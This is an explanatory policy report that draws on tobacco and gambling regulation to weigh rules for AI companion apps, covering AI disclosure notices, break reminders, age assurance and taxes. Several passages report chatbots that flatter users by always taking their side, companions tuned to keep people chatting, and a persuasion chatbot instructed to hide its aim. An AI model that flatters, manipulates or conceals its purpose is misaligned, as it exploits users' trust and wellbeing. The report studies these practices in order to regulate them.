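Picture warnings lead somewhat more smokers to quit than small text warnings do. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) labelled the packs of 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California for four weeks. Some packs got a standard American text warning on the side, and others got a picture warning on the front and back. In the picture group 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking, a difference of about one person in every 53. But the pictures were larger and better placed than the text, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the images.

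Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, analysed the same trial and concluded that the pictures changed behaviour because they were upsetting and memorable.

Warnings become less effective as people get used to them. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the impact of pack warnings on smokers declined over time in Australia, Canada and Britain. Alternating between two sets of warnings didn't seem to slow the decline, though making them bigger may have.

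### Plain packaging in Australia

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to ban logos and brand colours from cigarette packs. Every pack had to be the same drab colour, with the brand name in a standard font. By October 2025 plain packaging was in force in 25 jurisdictions, according to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work.

The economist Tasneem Chipty, the Australian government's expert, analysed surveys from 2001 to 2015. She estimated that the share of Australians who smoked was 0.55 percentage points lower than the earlier trend would have produced (*Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure*, 2016). The McCabe Centre, which supports the policy, equates this with about a quarter of the fall in smoking between 2012 and 2015. However, Australia enlarged its picture warnings at the same time as it introduced plain packaging, and Chipty's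 estimate covers both changes (*Tobacco Plain Packaging PIR*, 2016).

*Tobacco packaging design for reducing tobacco use* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review, found 51 studies of plain packs. Only one measured how many people smoked. It found that the share of people who smoked fell by 0.5 percentage points, but the reviewers had low confidence in this result. In a national study of 5,441 Australian smokers, the share who tried to quit rose from 20.2% before Australia introduced plain packs to 26.6% a year afterward. No study tested whether fewer people took up smoking.

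Later results are mixed. A study quoted in *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* (2020) found no fall in Australian smoking beyond existing trends. Cancer Council, a charity that supports plain packs, told Clarence Valley News that the study rested on incorrect assumptions, including that the only relevant difference between the places it compared was when they introduced plain packaging. In England, *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption* detected no change in how much each smoker smoked, although earlier research had found that fewer people smoked at all.

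Plain packaging has a much clearer effect on the packs' appeal. The share of English smokers who said they did "not at all" like the look of their pack rose from 16% in 2016 to 53% in 2018, though later surveys suggest that some of them got used to the new look. Plain packs may also reduce smoking by about half a percentage point. Smoking among Australian adults fell from 16.4% in 2013 to 11.1% in 2022–23 (Freeman, 2025). Unless the effect of the packs grew a great deal after 2015, most of that fall had other causes.

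### The ban on "light" and "mild"

Words on a pack can also falsely reassure people. "Light" cigarettes were no safer, because smokers drew harder on them and covered the filter holes. The European Union banned "light" and "mild" on packs from 2003, and the United States followed in 2010.

When the United States banned the word "light" on cigarette packs, manufacturers switched to colours. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold. A year after the ban, Connolly and Alpert (2014) found that 92% of smokers could easily identify their usual brand despite the new names.

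Plain packaging went further by also removing the colours, which *Effects of first exposure to plain cigarette packaging on smoking behaviour* lists among the ways of signalling a cigarette's strength. The Cochrane reviewers found that standard packs reduced the false belief that some cigarettes are less harmful than others, but only if the standard colour was dark.

### Picture warnings in the US courts

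A 2009 law directed the FDA to require warning pictures on the top half of the front and back of every cigarette pack (Myers, *New Study on Effectiveness of Graphic Cigarette Warnings*, 2016). The tobacco industry sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the nine pictures the FDA had chosen (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, *Pictures on cigarette packs, warning of smoking dangers, increased quit attempts*, 2016). The judges objected that the pictures were meant to stir emotion rather than convey facts, and that the FDA had no good evidence that they would reduce smoking.

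The trial by Brewer and colleagues later provided some of that evidence, but it makes the other objection harder to answer. If pictures work because they upset people, warnings that use them effectively are easier to challenge in court for the same reason.

American courts are more lenient when the government makes a company state something purely factual and uncontroversial about its product. The FDA relied on this when it issued eleven new warnings in 2020, and another appeals court accepted the argument in 2024. In January 2025 a trial judge in Texas put the warnings on hold again because the FDA had departed from the wording Congress wrote. American cigarette packs still had no picture warnings more than fifteen years after Congress ordered them.

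A notice that a companion is an AI should easily pass the factual test, but a warning that companions cause loneliness might fail because researchers still disagree about whether they do. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies show health messages to minors after an hour's use or late at night. A statement of how long the user has been online would be easier for a regulator to defend, since the company can verify it from its own logs.

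### What messages do to gamblers

Gambling sites can show a player a message while he plays and then record what he does. Most of these results appear in Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018), in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, who also ran the Norwegian study of loss limits:

| Message | What changed | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up after 1,000 slot games in a row | Players stopped in 45 of about 10,000 such sessions, up from 5 without it | Same session |
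| Pop-up that also compared the player with others and asked him to reflect | 1.39% stopped, compared with 0.67% for the simple pop-up | Same session |
| Notice on reaching 80% of a self-chosen monthly loss limit | 64% did better afterwards than similar players without a notice | One to seven months later |
| Statement of actual losses over three months | Players who had underestimated their losses bet and lost less | Next three months |

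Even with the ninefold increase in the first row, more than 99% of players carried on. Most players also never see a pop-up that appears only after 1,000 games. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* (Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which showing messages every half hour instead of every hour reached more people but didn't reduce gambling any further. It also reports that a forced pause sometimes worked as well without a message as with one.

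Messages about the player's own money look more promising. Norway's Norsk Tipping tells customers when they have lost 80% of the monthly limit they set themselves. Auer and colleagues compared 4,692 people who got this notice in early 2017 with players who didn't get it but were similar in age, sex, losses and taste in games. They measured expected losses, which are what a player's bets would cost on average, given the odds. By summer, these had risen by 10% in the notified group and 55% in the comparison group.

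The notice may not be the only reason these players lost less afterward. If two people lose the same amount and only one of them reaches 80% of her limit, she must have set a lower limit. She may have been more careful to begin with, and the limit itself could have held her losses down later. The notice also had no significant effect among the tenth of players who lost the most, nearly a quarter of whom Norsk Tipping's software classed as high-risk. The researchers excluded 40% of the people who got a notice because they couldn't find a comparable player who hadn't, and those excluded tended to be the biggest spenders.

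A randomised experiment with Norsk Tipping's customers avoids the problem of unequal groups. Every group that received feedback on its own gambling cut back compared with a group that received none. Also telling people how they compared with other players had no significant additional effect.

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Tobey and colleagues report that all twelve state companion laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some states require this notice at the start, and others require companies to repeat it or keep it visible during long conversations. New York's 2025 law requires it at the start and then at least every three hours. Several states have stricter rules for minors. In California, companies must remind known minors every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. Washington goes furthest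 by requiring companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. The European Union's AI Act has required a similar notice since August 2026.

Reminders repeated every three hours miss many heavy users. Someone who talks to a character for two hours every night spends fourteen hours a week with it and never sees one.

Most users already know they are talking to an AI without a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political position. Of those shown no label, at least 98% knew it was an AI, and almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. A prominent label made no meaningful difference to how far the chatbot changed people's views or how warmly they felt towards it.

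Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same in conversations closer to companionship. In their study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on their trust in it, their wish to use it again or their view of the conflict.

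People can know that their companion is an AI and still be happy with it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* quotes a Replika user who knows in the back of his head "that she's an AI" but says she makes him happy. A reminder that the companion is an AI gives such a user no new information.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users don't realise chatbots aren't real, and suggests reminders within the chat. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves when researchers led them to believe the chatbot was a person. These findings are a good reason for an honest notice at the start and for Washington's ban on claiming to be human, but a weaker reason to repeat the notice to someone who has known for a year that they are talking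 to a chatbot.

Repeated reminders might even harm users. In a February 2026 commentary, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that telling isolated people that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone (UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They also pointed out that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could deepen the attachment. They worry most that someone in despair might want to die to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in a final message.

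The commentary makes an argument and reports no experiment, but the sadness it describes is real. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. But that person felt sad without any official reminder, so the quotation is not evidence that reminders make things worse. No published experiment seems to have tested repeated reminders on people who are attached to a companion. Until one does, a cautious rule would require companions to disclose that they are AI at the start and to answer honestly whenever a user asks. During a crisis, it would suspend repeated reminders but still require referral to a helpline.

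### Break reminders and warnings about flattery

Companies' own break reminders, such as OpenAI's, resemble the simplest gambling pop-ups. If companion users behave like gamblers, nearly all will press the button to keep chatting. A short compulsory pause might work better, but it could cut off someone in distress.

Warnings about risk have had mixed results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also tested banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to return to it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But they felt just as understood by it, remained just as sure that they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise. Adding a warning that flattery harms relationships and well-being didn't help.

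The researchers worry that such labels give a false sense of protection. A regulator concerned with engagement might still value the drop in people's wish to return, though the study measured only what people said they would do after one conversation. The effect could also fade. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested live risk warnings in ChatGPT and Claude, cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings as they are repeated. Its participants saw the risk warnings for only about a week, which is too short to tell whether their attention would also decline.

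### Two sample notices

A generic notice might read:

> This character is an AI, not a person. Frequent use of AI companions may lead to emotional dependence. Remember to take breaks.

A personal one, which the app would show once a week, might read:

> Last week you spent 19 hours chatting with Mara, 7 more than the week before. You were still chatting after midnight on five nights. Is that about what you want?

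Below the personal notice would be buttons to set a limit, silence the app at night or carry on as before.

Little evidence supports the generic notice. Most users already know the information in its opening. They can easily assume the sentence about dependence applies to other people, and a company could challenge that sentence in court on the grounds that the science is contested. The advice to take breaks doesn't specify when or for how long. Everyone would also see the same words every time and would probably stop reading them within days.

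The personal notice is closer to what worked for gamblers. It contains facts the user may have underestimated and a prompt to judge them, and it changes every week. It leaves out how much other people use the app, because that comparison added little in the Norwegian experiment and might reassure someone whose use is below average.

A notice showing hours of use also has weaknesses. The Norwegian notices had no clear effect on the players who lost most, and regulators most want to reach their counterparts among companion users. Hours also differ from losses, since nineteen hours may suit a man who is too ill to leave the house, so the notice is worded as a question rather than a reprimand. It also covers only one app, so a user who divides her evenings equally between three would see a third of her total.

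The regulator should specify a notice's wording and placement as well as its facts. Otherwise a company could write "You and Mara shared 19 wonderful hours!" and present the same figure as an achievement. The notice should come from the app rather than from Mara, the companion, who might sound hurt. It should appear at a quiet time rather than in the middle of a conversation at 2 a.m. Gambling research shows why such details need protection. Galipeau and colleagues describe a venue owner who asked researchers to cut their messages from fifteen seconds four times an hour to ten seconds once an hour.

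### Disclosing how a companion was trained

Telling people a chatbot's aim can reduce its influence on them more than just telling them that it is a chatbot. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, one group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot shifted that group's views by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with about 13 points in the other groups.

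A similar notice for a companion might read, "We choose this character's replies partly by how likely you are to keep writing." Nobody has published a test of such a notice, and it could easily do less than the political one. People talk to a companion because they like it, so they are less likely to be suspicious of it than of a stranger's political campaign. The warnings about flattery didn't reduce the chatbot's influence, but they described only what it *might* do. The political notice quoted the chatbot's real instructions, so a specific statement may work better.

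Users can rely on such a statement only if the company is honest, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The regulator therefore needs much more information than the user does. A company could file its reward definitions and experiment logs with each major version, so that the regulator wouldn't need a subpoena to see them. The company would have to report whether users benefited as well as whether they came back.

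The public could get a shorter version that states whether the company rewards its companion in training for continued conversation, return visits or approval, and whether it used retention to choose between versions of the companion. Publishing the experiments in full would show competitors how to keep people talking, for example by revealing which farewell works best. A court might also block a requirement to publish them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report publicly how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A plain statement about a training reward is less controversial, but companies could still challenge a rule requiring it.

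Companies can also use published figures to reassure customers, as cigarette makers did with official tar and nicotine readings. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission withdrew its guidance allowing cigarette makers to cite those readings, and the European Union later banned them from packs. If companion companies had to publish only average session length, a company could advertise the shortest sessions in the industry while training its characters to bring people back several times a day.

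A claim such as "not designed to maximise your time" can mislead users, and so can a low average rate of flattery. A regulator could allow such claims only if they cover return visits and approval as well as time, and if any figures come from the kind of conversations that companion users have. Companies should need evidence from long-term use to call a product "non-addictive" or "healthy", and no company has yet published such evidence.

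## Setting and enforcing age rules

Disclosures leave the decision to the user, and legislators are reluctant to leave it to a child. Most companion laws therefore treat minors differently. Legislatures have to decide what minors may not have, and companies then have to work out which users are minors.

Age rules differ most in how they treat someone whose age the company doesn't know:

| Rule | What a known minor gets | What a user of unknown age gets |
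|---|---|---|
| Ban below an age | Nothing | Depends on whether the law requires a check |
| Restricted version for minors | A companion without certain features | Usually the full version |
| Parental controls | Whatever the parent allows | The full version |
| Protected version by default | The restricted version | The restricted version, until she shows she is an adult |

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from October 2025, would ban companions for minors. Connecticut has passed something close to a ban. Tobey and colleagues report that a company there may not offer minors a companion if it could reasonably foresee that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of almost any conversation, so a strict reading would leave few products that companies could lawfully offer minors. Most other states chose a restricted version, and New York chose the protected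 default.

### Raising the tobacco age to 21

The best evidence on age limits comes from the American campaign to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. Nearly 80% of adult daily smokers began smoking daily before 21, but only 46% before 18, so about a third began in the three years that the higher limit would cover. Philip Morris warned in a 1986 strategy paper that a minimum age of 21 "could gut our key young adult market".

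*Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* (Bryan, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) used surveys from 2009 to 2019 to compare states that raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 with states that didn't. If smoking fell by five percentage points in the first group and two in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the law would be a three-point reduction. The study found that the laws reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. It found no such effect among people aged 21 and over, whom the laws didn't cover, which makes it less likely that something else caused the reduction.

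Abouk, De and Pesko (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales*, studied state and local laws up to mid-2019 and also found sizeable falls in youth tobacco use, especially among pupils in their last year of school. They checked the surveys against shop sales, because a 19-year-old may be less willing to admit to smoking once she can't legally buy cigarettes. In the counties with the largest share of under-21s, cigarette sales fell by 12.4% and e-cigarette sales by 69.3%. The e-cigarette estimate looks too large for a rule that affected only the youngest adult buyers, so its direction is more believable than its size.

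A meta-analysis that searched the literature up to October 2025 found a much smaller effect. It pooled seven estimates from four studies and found that smoking fell by an estimated one percentage point among people aged 11 to 20. The margin of error ranged from a fall of three points to a rise of 0.3 points, so the laws may have had no effect on this group as a whole.

### Why the estimates differ

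Part of the gap comes from averaging across ages. Very few 12-year-olds smoke, so no law can reduce their smoking rate by three points. Suppose a law lowers smoking by 3 points among people aged 18 to 20 and by 0.5 points among children under 18, who make up 70% of the sample. The average fall is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.25 points, even though the law worked well for the people it was aimed at.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Agaku, Nkosi and colleagues (2022), in *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law*, compared states in a single year, 2019, and found that people aged 18 to 20 were 42% less likely to smoke in states that had already raised the age. But those states included California, where smoking was already low, and in a one-year comparison a difference that existed before the law can look like its effect. A comparison between states can also understate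 the effect, because by mid-2019, 482 cities and counties had their own laws, some of them in states that a researcher might count as having none.

Enforcement was weak. The federal government raised the minimum purchase age nationwide in December 2019, but in 2020 only 17% of school pupils who tried to buy cigarettes said a seller had refused them because of their age, only slightly more than the 14% in 2018. Pupils came to see buying tobacco in shops as harder, but 86% still thought it was easy to buy online. Abouk and colleagues note that the FDA had not issued its final rule on the new age by November 2022; it did so in 2024. One study cited in the meta-analysis found that state laws had no effect overall, but that smoking was lower where the laws required shops to hold a licence and set penalties for violations.

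How well an age limit works can depend on young people's older friends. More than three-quarters of smokers aged 16 and 17 get their cigarettes from other people, often 18-year-olds at the same school. Bryan and colleagues found that smoking also fell among younger pupils once 18-year-olds could no longer buy cigarettes. But 18-year-olds seem to have borrowed more e-cigarettes, probably from people over 21.

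Vaping complicates the results further. The new laws covered e-cigarettes as well as cigarettes. Earlier laws that set a minimum age only for e-cigarettes may have pushed some teenagers towards smoking, according to five of the six studies that Abouk and colleagues cite on the point.

An age limit can still reduce use even if some minors get around it. It probably works best when it also covers close substitutes and stops minors from getting the product from people close to their own age. AI companions are easier to control than cigarettes in one way, because the company deals directly with users and can recheck their ages at any time. But a minor can keep using a borrowed account long after a borrowed cigarette would be finished.

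### Bans by year of birth

Some governments have gone further and banned tobacco sales to anyone born after a set date, so the minimum age rises by a year every year. Since 2021, Brookline, Massachusetts, has barred sales to people born in 2000 or later. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2024, and other towns have copied it. New Zealand passed a national version in 2022 for people born from 2009 onwards, but repealed it in 2024 together with its nicotine limit. The Maldives began enforcing a ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007 onwards. Britain's legislation bans sales to people born from 2009 onwards, starting in January 2027. No country has had such a ban long enough to show how it affects smoking.

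A ban on anyone born after a certain year makes sense for a product that a government wants to phase out. It would be a poor fit for companions, which help some adults. It would also be hard to enforce online, because a company would eventually have to tell a 40-year-old from a 41-year-old, and it could only do that by checking documents.

### How companies estimate age

"Age assurance" covers any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the user types in a date of birth. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave an adult age.

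Behavioural estimation infers age from how someone uses the product. Companion companies have unusually rich data for this because users talk about homework, teachers and parents. But a 40-year-old teacher also talks about homework, and an adult may play a schoolboy in a story. The method needs some history before it works, so it is weakest for new users. It also requires software to search private conversations for signs of age.

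Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such products in 2024. On one set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. No product was best at everything, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

An average error of three years is a serious problem near the age limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the software would classify about 30% of 16-year-olds as 18 or older. Halving the error would still let through about 15%. A company can instead require further proof of age from anyone who looks younger than 25, as many shops do for alcohol. Only about 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass on their faces alone, but 78% of 22-year-olds would have to provide that proof.

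Document checks, which compare an identity card with a live photo of the user, are the most precise method for people who have a card and are willing to show it. None of these methods can identify who uses the phone after the check.

A device can also send apps an age signal based on what someone entered when setting it up. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires app developers to request this signal from the operating system or app store, according to a California Legislature analysis. Users then don't have to prove their age to every app, but the signal will be wrong if whoever set up the device entered a false age.

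An Australian government trial of dozens of products concluded in 2025 that age assurance can work, but that no single method suits every use. Companies are starting to rely on estimates of chatbot users' ages based on their behaviour, but there seem to be no published independent error rates for this method.

### What the errors cost

Suppose a companion has 1 million users, 10% of them minors. An age check that misses 10% of minors lets 10,000 through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of adults, it restricts 45,000 adults. A third of the users it flags are then adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

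Other invented settings for the same million users show the trade-off:

| Approach | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who get the minors' version |
|---|---|---|
| The check above | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| A stricter setting that misses 2% of minors and flags 20% of adults | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| A device flag that 40% of parents switch on | 60,000 | 0 |
| Protected version by default, if 30% of adults never take the check | Up to 10,000 | 301,500 |

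The best setting depends on what the minors' version lacks. If it only stops the companion from pleading when users say goodbye, 180,000 adults lose almost nothing, and the strict setting is clearly better. If minors get no companion at all, the same setting cuts off 180,000 adults, some of whom may have nobody else to talk to. A legislature should therefore decide on the restrictions and the accuracy of the check together, accepting a crude check for a mild restriction but requiring a precise one and a quick way to appeal for a ban.

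### What companies do for teenagers

In October 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of these conversations a day. After the ban, they could still use the app to make stories and videos. The company said that fewer than 10% of its users were minors, but it based that figure on the ages users had given, so the true share was probably higher.

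OpenAI kept its teenage users but gave them a different product. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating which accounts belong to minors from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is used. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the protected version, which adults can leave by verifying their age with a selfie or identity document. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

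An adult mistaken for a minor loses more on Character.AI, because she loses access to the conversation itself. Failing to identify a minor may also be more serious there, since she gets a product that the company considers unsuitable for her. In both cases, the companies know how often the estimates are wrong, but the public does not.

### Duties to check age

Most companion laws protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is one. This rewards companies for not asking users' ages. Colorado and Georgia instead require companies to estimate them.

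The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) applies the state's duty to all account holders and other users from January 2027. The details are in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would bar companies from relying on self-declaration alone or making an identity document the only option. A company would have to reconsider its age estimate when new evidence appeared, such as a user who keeps mentioning her high school classes. It could not treat someone as an adult just because a check was inconclusive.

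The state issued a revised draft in October. On 26 October, with final rules still pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber has a point, because companies can't easily buy and test an age check in the few weeks between a final rule and the date it takes effect.

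Georgia's duty starts in July 2027 and is much narrower. PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* explains that companies must check age before giving access to features that may generate sexually explicit content. A company could therefore offer a clingy companion without checking age if the companion avoids such content, although Georgia's other protections would still apply to users the company knows are minors.

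The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars the restricted features for every user until the company has used an approved method to determine that she isn't a minor. The company can rely on a user's own statement about her age only if she says she is a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Like weaker laws elsewhere, the law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company can't avoid the restrictions by never checking ages, because it then can't lawfully offer the features to anyone. The law firm Fox Rothschild also reads the text this way.

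Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in ..." (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It also burdens adults the most, because restrictions such as the limit on memory apply to them until they prove their age. California's new law also requires age assurance, as well as default settings that only a parent can change (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*).

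### Objections about privacy and access

To identify minors, a company has to check adults too. CCIA (2026), in a letter asking Georgia's governor to veto the state's bill, warned that holding identity documents and face scans makes a company or contractor a target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had breached one of its contractors and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision. The risk is worse for AI companions because a thief who could link a name to someone's conversations could use them for blackmail.

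New York addresses this by requiring companies to delete the information as soon as the check is over and to use it for nothing else. Colorado's draft would also accept a cryptographic proof that shows only whether someone is a minor. These measures address much of the objection if companies follow them. The Australian trial found that some suppliers kept more data than they needed because they expected regulators might ask for it. A regulator should therefore inspect the suppliers and the appeals process as well as the companion company.

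To avoid checking everyone's age, Ambrose proposes letting parents flag a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to comply with the flag. This is the best option for privacy and places no burden on adult users, but it doesn't protect children whose parents don't switch it on, who may well be the least supervised. A regulator could treat the flag as conclusive evidence that a user is a child without treating its absence as evidence that the user is an adult.

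Age rules can also deprive minors of something useful. CCIA argued that a 16-year-old has different needs from a 7-year-old and asked New York to cover only children under 13. Their needs do differ, but that limit would have excluded the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI. Separate rules for younger and older teenagers would answer the objection better. For instance, a 16-year-old could keep a companion that remembers her exams but doesn't make her feel guilty for logging off. Losing access is most serious under a ban, because a teenager who can't talk to her parents may lose a source of support or move to an app that doesn't check ages.

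Courts may also consider what content an age check restricts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify age, and accepted the burden on adults because the state may keep such material from children. Georgia's duty concerns similar material. New York's check restricts access to flattery and expressions of opinion, which are mostly lawful for children to hear, so the Texas decision supports it much less.

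### Adults whom age rules leave out

A tobacco age limit reaches most future smokers at the age when they would start. No similar pattern is known for AI companions. If Character.AI's figure is even roughly right, about nine in ten of its users are adults, and a rule for minors doesn't change the product those adults use. The trials that found attachment and sadness at parting were conducted on adults. An isolated man of 45 may be at greater risk than a sociable girl of 17, and a company can't learn that from an age check.

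When protections apply by default, adults keep them only until they prove their age. The adults most attached to their companions have the strongest reason to prove it, and would probably be among the first. Even young users lose the protections abruptly at eighteen.

Gambling regulators have found ways to make the cutoff at 18 less abrupt. In 2025 Britain limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. Norway's compulsory loss limits apply to customers of every age. A companion law could likewise keep some protections in place until 25, and let any adult choose the minors' version without giving a reason. Where a restriction barely inconveniences users, as with the rule on goodbyes, it is simplest to apply it to everyone, so nobody has to prove their age to benefit from it.

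## Using taxes, advertising limits and pricing rules

Taxes, advertising limits and pricing rules leave a product on sale but change how much a company gains when people use it more, whereas age rules decide who may use it.

### What a higher price does to smoking

The World Health Organization counts taxes among the most effective ways to reduce smoking. Smokers pay the tax every time they buy a pack, even if they have stopped noticing warnings. A higher price can stop some people from starting, lead others to quit, and make those who continue smoke less.

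Economists measure how demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Burton, Sharpe and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food*, summarised 50 systematic reviews and found that a 10% price rise reduces demand for tobacco by about 5%. That figure is the midpoint of four pooled estimates, two of which concern cigars and hand-rolled tobacco, whose buyers respond more strongly to price. The other two estimates, for tobacco demand, are −0.31 in the short run and −0.43 in the long run, and come mostly from studies of middle-income countries.

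Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $8, half of it tax, and a town buys 1,000 packs a week. The government adds 80 cents of tax, which raises the price by 10%. At a price elasticity of −0.43, sales eventually fall to 957 packs. The industry's weekly income falls from $4,000 to $3,828, while tax revenue rises from $4,000 to $4,594. Tax revenue can fall, however, if smokers respond more strongly to price. *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* modelled a tax rise in England together with a cap on manufacturers' prices. When the model used the stronger responses implied by the tax authority's figures, tax receipts fell by more than £1 billion over five years.

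Young people and people on low incomes respond most to tobacco tax rises. *Projecting the impact of strengthened tobacco control policy on disparities* simulated a $1.50 tax rise in American states. It used elasticities from earlier research of −0.52 for young adults near or below the poverty line and −0.12 for better-off adults aged 25 and over.

### Fairness and smuggling

Critics object that tobacco taxes take a larger share of income from the poor. Burton and colleagues reply that poorer smokers, who often smoke more to begin with, cut back more and so gain more in health. This is true of the group as a whole, but it doesn't help a poor smoker who can't quit. If she smokes a pack a day, the extra 80 cents costs her $292 a year. Governments can spend some of the revenue on helping smokers like her to stop.

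Smokers can also switch to cheaper brands or untaxed cigarettes. *Equity implications of tobacco taxation* notes that a fixed tax per cigarette limits switching to cheaper brands by narrowing the price gap between brands. Smuggling is harder to deal with. Divino, Ehrl and colleagues (2023) used Brazilian health surveys in *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption* and found that people who smoke illicit cigarettes are less sensitive to price.

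Tobacco companies have long cited smuggling as a reason not to raise taxes. The usual reply is that smuggling also depends on enforcement. Britain cut the illicit share of its cigarette market from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth over the next decade or so, while keeping taxes high. But a government can evidently raise a tax higher than it can enforce. In Australia, which has some of the world's most expensive cigarettes, tobacco tax revenue fell by more than half between 2019–20 and 2024–25, largely because smokers turned to the black market.

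### Full and partial advertising bans

Saffer and Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduced consumption, whereas limited bans had little or no effect. Blecher (2008) studied 30 developing countries and estimated that comprehensive bans reduced consumption by about 24% and limited bans by 14%. Countries that ban all advertising may also be stricter about smoking in other ways, so these estimates could be too high.

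A partial advertising ban is less effective than a full one because companies can move their spending. After the United States banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio in 1971, cigarette companies spent more on magazines, billboards and sponsorship. The ban also ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been giving to anti-smoking messages. American cigarette makers now spend most of their marketing money on price discounts, which also reduce the effect of taxes.

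In 2021, Norway banned advertising by foreign gambling companies. A survey reported in 2023 estimated that 23,000 Norwegians had severe gambling problems, half as many as four years earlier, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. The number at risk of problems fell from 122,000 to 93,000.

The ban may have contributed, but we can't prove it from the figures. They come from surveys taken before and after the ban, which took effect partway through the period, and there is no comparison with a similar country that kept the advertisements. Ståle Pallesen, a professor at the University of Bergen, also credits tighter payment restrictions by banks and a debt registry that Norway introduced in 2019. The registry lets lenders see what an applicant already owes, which makes it harder to borrow money to gamble. Roughly one adult in 200 is a severe problem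 gambler, so a modest change in who answers the survey could noticeably change the estimate.

### Britain's higher duty on online gaming

In April 2026 Britain raised its duty on online casino and slot games from 21% to 40% of what operators keep after paying winnings. According to the government's policy paper, *Gambling duty changes* (2025), this increase and a smaller one for online betting in 2027 are meant to raise more than £1 billion a year. The government also wants to discourage companies from steering customers towards the games it considers most harmful. The duty on betting in shops stays at 15%, so a company keeps more of each pound it wins there than of each pound it wins from online slots.

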